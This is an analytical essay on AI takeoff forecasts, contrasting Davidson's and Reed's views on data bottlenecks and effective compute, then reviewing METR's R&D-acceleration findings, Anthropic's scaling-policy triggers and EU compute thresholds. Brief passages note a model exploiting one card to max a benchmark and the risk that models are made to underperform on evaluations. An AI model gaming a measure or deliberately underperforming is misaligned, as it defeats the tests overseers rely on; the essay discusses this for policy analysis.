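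His examples show that one learning algorithm can work in several fields, but not that it can do so with little data. AlphaZero had to play an enormous number of games of each kind, which was possible because the rules gave it a perfect simulator and a clear winner. Transformer describes a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of self-driving cars, which also improved through repeated practice. The cars took decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety and other practical concerns limited how fast each round of learning could go.

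People are a better example for Davidson's purpose. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. This proves that efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show how long automated researchers would take to discover how to achieve it. The 20 hours also exclude the more than ten years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and other people move.

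### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job. Four months from each of 1,000 people is 4,000 months, or 333 years, which is 600,000 hours at about 150 working hours a month.

Reed guessed that teaching models to program without the internet would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. Even 10 billion hours is about 17,000 times more than Davidson's recordings would provide. The two estimates are compatible because Reed was thinking of today's models, while Davidson assumes a much better learner. But the gap shows roughly how much automated researchers would have to improve sample efficiency before four months of recordings could replace something like the internet's stock of code.

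Money probably wouldn't be the main obstacle. Recording 1,000 people in each of 1,000 jobs would take 600 million hours. Paying each person an extra $10 an hour would cost $6 billion, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

However, 300 years of experience spread over 1,000 people would include no more than four months from each person, so no recording would show the whole of a court case or building project that lasted three years. The recordings might show many people at different stages of such projects, but not how one person's early decision affected the result. Some specialised jobs may not have 1,000 good workers to record. Davidson accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because AI would have to follow the person who does the job, much as an apprentice would.

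Reed thinks the process would be slower even with full cooperation. He told Transformer that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, it would still take months to collect enough data to begin. He said the first attempt would fail, and researchers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects many small delays like these to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

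### Reed's case against simulation

Automated researchers could try simulating jobs instead of relying on recordings. Reed argues that they can't simulate work well without understanding it, and can't understand it without the experience the simulation was meant to provide.

They would also have trouble telling whether they had succeeded. Reed reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. A company could therefore raise its score without producing more usable fixes. If this happens in programming, where tests are easy to run, it should be worse in politics or management. Reed imagines a model evaluating whether its successor is better at winning presidential elections, using only a benchmark for winning them.

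Davidson has a good answer for AI research itself, because the company can test whether a new training method produces a better model instead of trusting a simulation. For other work, he would combine varied digital tasks with a small number of real ones. Whether a few real tasks are enough depends on how much harm the remaining mistakes would do. A model could still learn most of the work of an accounts department from an imperfect simulation, but a model trained that way for surgery might learn a habit that kills patients.

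Reed extends his objection to learning algorithms, asking how researchers could tell which of two algorithms learns better on the job without a varied set of real jobs to test them on. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes tests that don't need customers, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on pre-1700 texts can work out general relativity. Much of the case that each skill needs its own data comes from Patel's earlier essays, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

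Tests like these could identify a better general learner, which weakens Reed's objection, but they couldn't show that the learner was ready for a particular job. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't do the work of his video editor.

Reed's most original argument is about information that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can look up how many people will buy a new product, because many of them will decide only when they see it and its price. A company learns whether its product is any good from millions of such decisions, and a more intelligent simulator can't recover them from old data before people make them. Reed compares this to preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

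This applies more to some jobs than to others. A bookkeeper follows rules that people have already written down, and someone can check the accounts the same day. The manager of a new business needs to predict what customers and rivals will do. People can't do this perfectly either, so AI could outperform them with an imperfect simulation. To get much better than that, it would need to try things and wait for the results.

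Davidson largely accepts that AI will need real-world data after the explosion. He and Reed disagree about how much it will need and how long collecting it will take. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them throughout the economy, while Davidson thinks a brief period of data collection could come first.

### Firms that keep their data

The four-month plan assumes that companies will cooperate. Davidson considers this a bigger uncertainty than the time needed to record people. Many companies have an advantage over their rivals because they have data nobody else has. If an AI company trained a general model on that data, the rivals could buy access to the same skills. AI companies now attract business customers by promising not to train on the customers' data.

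Davidson expects some reluctant companies to sell their data when the price is high enough. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from its data, and an AI trained on that data would create $5 billion of value across the economy. Any price between those figures would leave both sides better off. The AI company could pay in its own shares.

The deal could still fail if several companies hold data that is useful only in combination. If five such companies each demand $2 billion, the AI company would have to pay $10 billion for something worth $5 billion. Davidson acknowledges that owners may hold out like this, and that some chief executives would prefer to keep running their businesses.

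Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a separate model for one customer. The customer keeps its advantage, and competition then pushes other companies to make similar deals. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. Staff might resist, the law might limit the use of customers' data, and some companies might not trust the AI company to keep its promise. We can also infer little from his estimate about government departments and other organisations that face no competitors.

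Reed suggests that AI companies might get around these refusals by entering industries themselves. An AI company that ran its own accounting firm would have its own clients and could learn from their complaints. But it would have to build a business in each industry, which is slow and expensive.

### Evidence that research is getting faster

The best public evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

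The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

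METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

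Faster research doesn't necessarily mean less need for data. Anthropic could have used AI to build training tasks more quickly, which would support Davidson's view that automation can relieve the shortage, but it could also have bought more data from outside. The public figures don't distinguish between these possibilities. They also cover tasks with clear goals, for which practice data is easiest to produce.

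Davidson takes METR's findings as evidence that each improvement in AI adds more research labour than he had thought. He still believes that an explosion may or may not happen, and notes that METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months but wasn't confident about this. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

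Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, studied public pretraining datasets from 2019 onwards. Patel says that most of the improvements came from better filters and better ways of generating text. He points out that machine learning researchers can develop these without being experts in law or medicine.

Automated researchers could also improve pretraining data by writing a filter, training a small model on the filtered text, measuring the loss, and repeating the process thousands of times. This makes pretraining data one of the easier inputs to automate. But a filter only finds good text that somebody has already written, so this kind of progress is likely to slow as the filtered data approaches the quality of the best human writing. Preparing RL tasks for office work is different, because developers still pay experts to explain what a good result looks like.

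### Evidence that models need less experience

Researchers can test whether models need less prepared data by giving them an unfamiliar task and seeing how quickly they learn. Epoch AI does this with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game. The models explore a wilderness, try to complete up to 21 objectives, and can take notes between games. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

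At the launch in July 2026, models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), they kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the available decks of cards, although the choice of deck can double a player's best possible score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A guide written by an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though Epoch AI later got better results with a more detailed guide.

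Newer models learn from practice. Epoch AI now measures this by comparing a model's best scores in two setups. In one, the model plays ten games and only the last two count. In the other, it plays two games and both count. The difference is what the model gained from eight practice games. In July, this difference was roughly zero or negative for every model tested. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

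This supports Davidson's prediction that models will need less data prepared for each task, since playing eight times is very little practice compared with training. However, the result comes from only one game. Developers might also have trained the newer models on other games or on taking notes, in which case the result would be evidence of better training data as well as better learning. Earlier models gained little from playing 18 times instead of ten, so it's unclear how far the improvement would continue with more practice.

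It can also be hard to choose a good measure. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card that let it avoid much of the game's strategy. Epoch AI's best human player had used it too, but Epoch AI banned the card to measure broader learning. Someone who knew the game had to notice the problem and decide what should count. An automated researcher building a simulation of an unfamiliar job would have to make the same kind of decision.

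ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, counting only the levels that the model completed. Like the newer results on EBR-bench, this suggests that models are getting better at learning from little experience when they can act and quickly see what happens.

The evidence on synthetic data is less favourable to full automation. Developers can have a model write many mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers prove correct. But in some of the earlier experiments on generated text, the best mixtures included human writing. None of those experiments tested whether AI can build a useful training environment for a job that no expert has explained to it.

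### What success would do to a single index

Davidson uses "sample efficiency" to mean both learning from few examples and applying what was learned to new situations, because he suspects the two go together. Whether they do affects how well a single index can describe capability.

The earlier formula for a skill's effective stock of data can show why. Let s be the improvement in how much a model learns from each example:

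D*ᵢ = s × (Dᵢ + Σ tᵢⱼDⱼ)

In the earlier example, with t at 0.01, a developer's 1,000 units of programming data counted as 10 units for contract work. If automated researchers raise s from 1 to 100, effective data rises to 100,000 units for programming and 1,000 for contract work. Both skills improve greatly, but programming still has 100 times as much. If each tenfold increase in effective data adds 20 points to a score, the model remains 40 points better at programming.

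If the new algorithm also raises t to 0.5, the amounts become 100,000 and 50,000, and the gap shrinks to 6 points. A developer's choice of training tasks would matter much less, and one index would approximate most skills well. Reed's warning that sample efficiency can't help when there is no data applies fully only if t stays at zero.

Davidson's phases suggest that effective compute would become a less accurate index of capability before it became a more accurate one. During the explosion, AI would become far better at research while its skill at many other jobs rose much more slowly. Effective compute measured from research tasks could grow a thousandfold with little change in the share of other work that AI could do. That share would then rise quickly as companies supplied recordings and feedback, perhaps with no further improvement in algorithms. A forecaster using one curve would overestimate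 automation at first and might then underestimate how fast it grew.

Exclusive data deals would make the index less useful for comparing models. Two insurers could start with the same general model and end up with versions that were good at different things. A forecaster could still measure the general model's ability to learn, but would also need to know what data each insurer had supplied.

If automated research succeeded, effective training compute would therefore probably become a usable index of capability again for digital work that computers can check easily, where AI can produce its own practice. For other work, the shortage would be of verification and feedback instead of examples. Forecasters would also have to account for how long it takes in each job to find out whether a decision was right, which could be a few seconds for a computer program and several years for a medical treatment.

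## What the answer changes in takeoff forecasts and compute-based rules

Delays in collecting data can make a forecast badly wrong even if the forecaster knows effective compute exactly. Suppose all cognitive work is divided into ten groups of tasks with equal economic value. AI can do the easiest group with 1 unit of effective compute and the hardest with 10,000, and each group needs about 2.8 times as much as the one before. The fifth, seventh, eighth and tenth groups also need data that nobody has collected yet. Forecasters measure effective compute with general benchmarks, and the missing data wouldn't affect scores on those.

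| Effective compute | Automated share if data grows with compute | Automated share if compute grows alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 60% |

At an effective compute of 10,000, one path gives 100% and the other 60%. The two paths are identical until effective compute reaches about 60, when the fifth group's data first matters. At METR's rate of thirteenfold growth a year, that takes 19 months, during which a forecaster who ignored data would make no errors.

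The difference between automating 60% and 100% of research tasks is larger than 40 percentage points may suggest. In METR's formula, automating 60% makes people 2.5 times as productive, while automating 100% means they no longer limit the pace of research.

The example assumes that compute can't replace the missing data. If 100 times more compute could make up for it, the second path would also reach 100%, but only at an effective compute of a million.

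### Three ways to repair the curve

The easiest repair is to keep one curve and widen its error band. The forecaster has no past errors to base the width on, and so has to judge how much missing data might matter. A wide band is good enough for a short forecast, or for a decision that would be the same at 60% and 100%. It works badly for predicting the path of automation because the errors don't cancel out over time. A forecast that is too high at an effective compute of 100 will probably still be too high at 1,000.

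Another option is a curve that shifts with the mix of inputs, so that the automated share depends on both effective compute and the amount of data. At an effective compute of 10,000, the forecaster only needs to know how many of the four missing datasets developers have collected, since each adds 10 points. At 100, the forecaster also needs to know which groups the new datasets cover, because one for the fifth group raises the share to 50%, while one for the tenth has no effect yet. This kind of curve is good enough when a shortage affects most skills similarly, as a shortage of web text might, or when developers collect datasets in a predictable order.

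If neither is true, forecasters need separate curves for different groups of tasks. Ten groups would require ten compute thresholds and ten guesses about when the data will arrive, where Davidson's original framework has two fixed points. Two curves may be enough for many purposes, one for AI research and one for the rest of the economy. If all the AI research tasks were in the six groups that already have data, AI could fully automate AI research when it could do only 60% of cognitive work overall.

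### Why the error is largest when chips are fixed

Now suppose that developers collect the four missing datasets one after another, taking nine months for each. The table compares ordinary growth with a software intelligence explosion that raises effective compute 10,000-fold in a year. All figures are months from the start:

| Group | Enough compute, ordinary growth | Enough compute, explosion | Data ready |
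|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 19 | 5 | 9 |
| Seventh | 29 | 8 | 18 |
| Eighth | 34 | 9 | 27 |
| Tenth | 43 | 12 | 36 |

Under ordinary growth, every dataset is ready before developers have the compute to use it, so the single curve is exactly right even though it leaves out data. In the explosion, only the fifth group's data becomes available within the year, so AI can do 70% of the work after 12 months and all of it after 36. The same curve predicts full automation two years too early.

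The historical record helps forecasters least when the number of chips is fixed, because that number has always grown along with algorithms and training data. Developers then can't make up for missing training data by buying more chips.

The error disappears if data collection speeds up too. If automated researchers needed only two months for each dataset, all four would be ready in time. Davidson's plan to record many jobs at once for four months would also keep the delay short. Reed, however, expects delays to add several years.

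### What critics found in Davidson's model

A published critique of Davidson's model identifies a related problem in the model's code. Users choose how much effective compute full automation requires and how large the gap is between 20% and full automation. The code calculates the requirement for every other level from those two numbers. It divides the full-automation requirement by u⁴ for 50% automation, by u⁷ for 20%, and by u^9.5 for 5%, where u is the seventh root of the gap.

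Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need huge RL runs, and raises the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP while keeping the requirement for 20% automation at 1e32. The code then lowers the requirement for 5% automation about twelvefold, even though the user has learned nothing new about the easy tasks. In the model, investors start investing heavily in AI when it can do 6% of tasks, and this now happens about two and a half years earlier.

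Davidson responded that if the harder tasks are bunched closely together, the easier ones probably are too. That is reasonable if one general cause, such as the value of extra compute, determines the spacing of all tasks, but much less so if the hard tasks are hard because they lack data.

The critic also disputes Davidson's claim that a takeoff lasting more than ten years would mean full automation is very hard to develop. AI might automate the easy tasks quickly and then stall for lack of good data, and investors could then lose interest. The takeoff would be long even if full automation didn't require an extreme amount of compute. The critic shows that running the model can't rule out this scenario, because the model doesn't represent it, but doesn't show that the scenario is likely.

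The critic's version of the code stops changes at the top of the curve from affecting the bottom, which fixes the problem with the easy tasks. But effective compute still determines the automated share, so the two paths in the ten-group example would still look the same.

### Effective compute in Anthropic's safety policy

AI companies have also used effective compute to decide when to test models for dangerous abilities. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, defined it as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning. Anthropic tracked it with measures such as loss on a test set. OpenAI planned to run its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, but didn't define the term.

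Thomas Larsen objected that Anthropic's definition of effective compute didn't specify which methods counted as the baseline or at what scale to compare them. It also didn't explain how to count post-training improvements that leave the loss unchanged. Letting a model reason step by step, for example, can make it much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. He suggested using benchmark scores instead, with thorough safety tests after every 5% improvement on some simple benchmark. A developer could cheat by making its model do badly on the benchmark, but Larsen pointed out that effective compute has the same weakness, because calculating it also requires a benchmark.

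Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to undergo one. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question.

A weighted average can hide a large improvement in one area. If a new model's effective compute is ten times higher for coding and unchanged for science, an equally weighted average on a log scale is only 3.2 times higher. The model would not trigger the assessment, even if its coding ability made it dangerous.

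Anthropic's policy tracked post-training separately from effective compute. Anthropic had no metric for post-training gains, so it also required an assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated.

Anthropic's first policy also called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and dangerous levels of capability. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish such a buffer and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts in October 2024.

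Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version found, has no effective-compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. This lets the company respond to a large improvement in a single skill, but outsiders can no longer calculate when the rule should apply.

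Anthropic's policy still uses the idea in a footnote about AI research. One of the policy's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency normally each grow threefold over some period, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold scaleup in the same period.

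It is hard to tell when a company crosses this threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's range for the speedup at Anthropic as roughly 1.3-fold to 3-fold. In the footnote's example, that range would mean an effective scaleup of 17-fold to 729-fold. The answer also depends on which abilities count towards the aggregate, since METR's conclusion was about well-specified tasks.

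On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

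### How the EU counts training compute

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these problems by counting raw operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The provider can also try to show that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, such as the quality of its training data and how many people use it.

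The Act's explanatory text counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Every operation counts equally, however much it adds to the model's abilities. A developer that used 8e24 FLOP for pretraining, 1.5e24 for RL and 1e24 to generate data would reach 1.05e25 and cross the threshold.

That wording is less clear about changes made after release, when another company may fine-tune the model for its own use. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that developers may fine-tune one model many times, so recalculating its compute and repeating every test each time would be very burdensome. They suggest testing modified versions periodically and whenever the changes amount to a new model family.

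### Three objections to adding up FLOP

Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind policy writers object to adding up operations across training stages for three reasons. The first is that operations at different stages don't contribute equally to capability. The large improvement from GPT-4o to o1 after a little extra training suggests this.

They also argue that the totals leave out compute that matters. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, current rules typically count only the small model's training. If a developer could repeat DistilBERT's result with a teacher trained on 2e25 FLOP, the student would be almost as capable but count as only 6e23 FLOP, far below the EU threshold. Rules also leave out the compute that goes into reward models, which score a model's attempts during RL. The EU does count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which took about a quarter of the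 pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. But developers now also use models to write whole training environments, which are harder to include in a FLOP count.

Finally, the totals don't account for tools or reasoning time. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes the underlying model much better at programming by connecting it to outside tools, without any more training.

Epoch AI notes that if better pretraining algorithms were the only change, regulators could update the compute threshold from time to time. This would be like adjusting the multiplier on a single capability curve. Updating the threshold doesn't work when the mix of training methods changes, because two models with the same total training compute can then have very different abilities.

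### The defence of a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each link is imperfect. They argue that regulators should use compute only to decide which models to examine, and base most safety requirements on the results.

For a filter, ease of use matters more than precision. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, so they can put security in place before the model exists, and cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. The threshold also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 1e25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, and for a 1e26 FLOP run about $70 million. In the ten-group example, a regulator could use one threshold for both paths and then test whether a model can do 60%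 of the work or all of it.

This defence works well against false alarms, which cause some unnecessary testing. It is weaker against dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, because they may go untested. A developer with unusually good data for one dangerous skill could build such a model with little compute.

A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set a general reporting threshold of 1e26 operations but a threshold of 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In effect, it treated biology as having its own relationship between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler are unsure that the separate threshold makes sense, because data quality matters much more for specialised biology tools. Such tools also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many developers.

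They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. RL can now take a much larger share, so the EU's broader count is safer. They did expect post-training to improve models, and suggested setting thresholds perhaps ten times lower to allow for future gains.

Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in law. Regulators would have to choose a benchmark, wait until the model existed to measure it, and trust developers not to make their models underperform. Checking the figure could also expose a company's trade secrets. They thought effective compute was better suited to companies' internal decisions, such as when to run safety tests. Anthropic used it for that purpose but later stopped.

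Raw compute thresholds also go out of date, and it isn't obvious which way regulators should move them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a 1e25 FLOP model two years later with about 1.1e24 FLOP, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would cover many more small developers, and experience might show that models near the threshold are fairly harmless. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that automatically stays at a tenth of the largest training run. Mohri and colleagues estimate that today's largest pretraining runs use 5e26 FLOP, which would put that threshold at 5e25. Some models above the EU's 1e25 threshold would then escape scrutiny even though their abilities hadn't changed.
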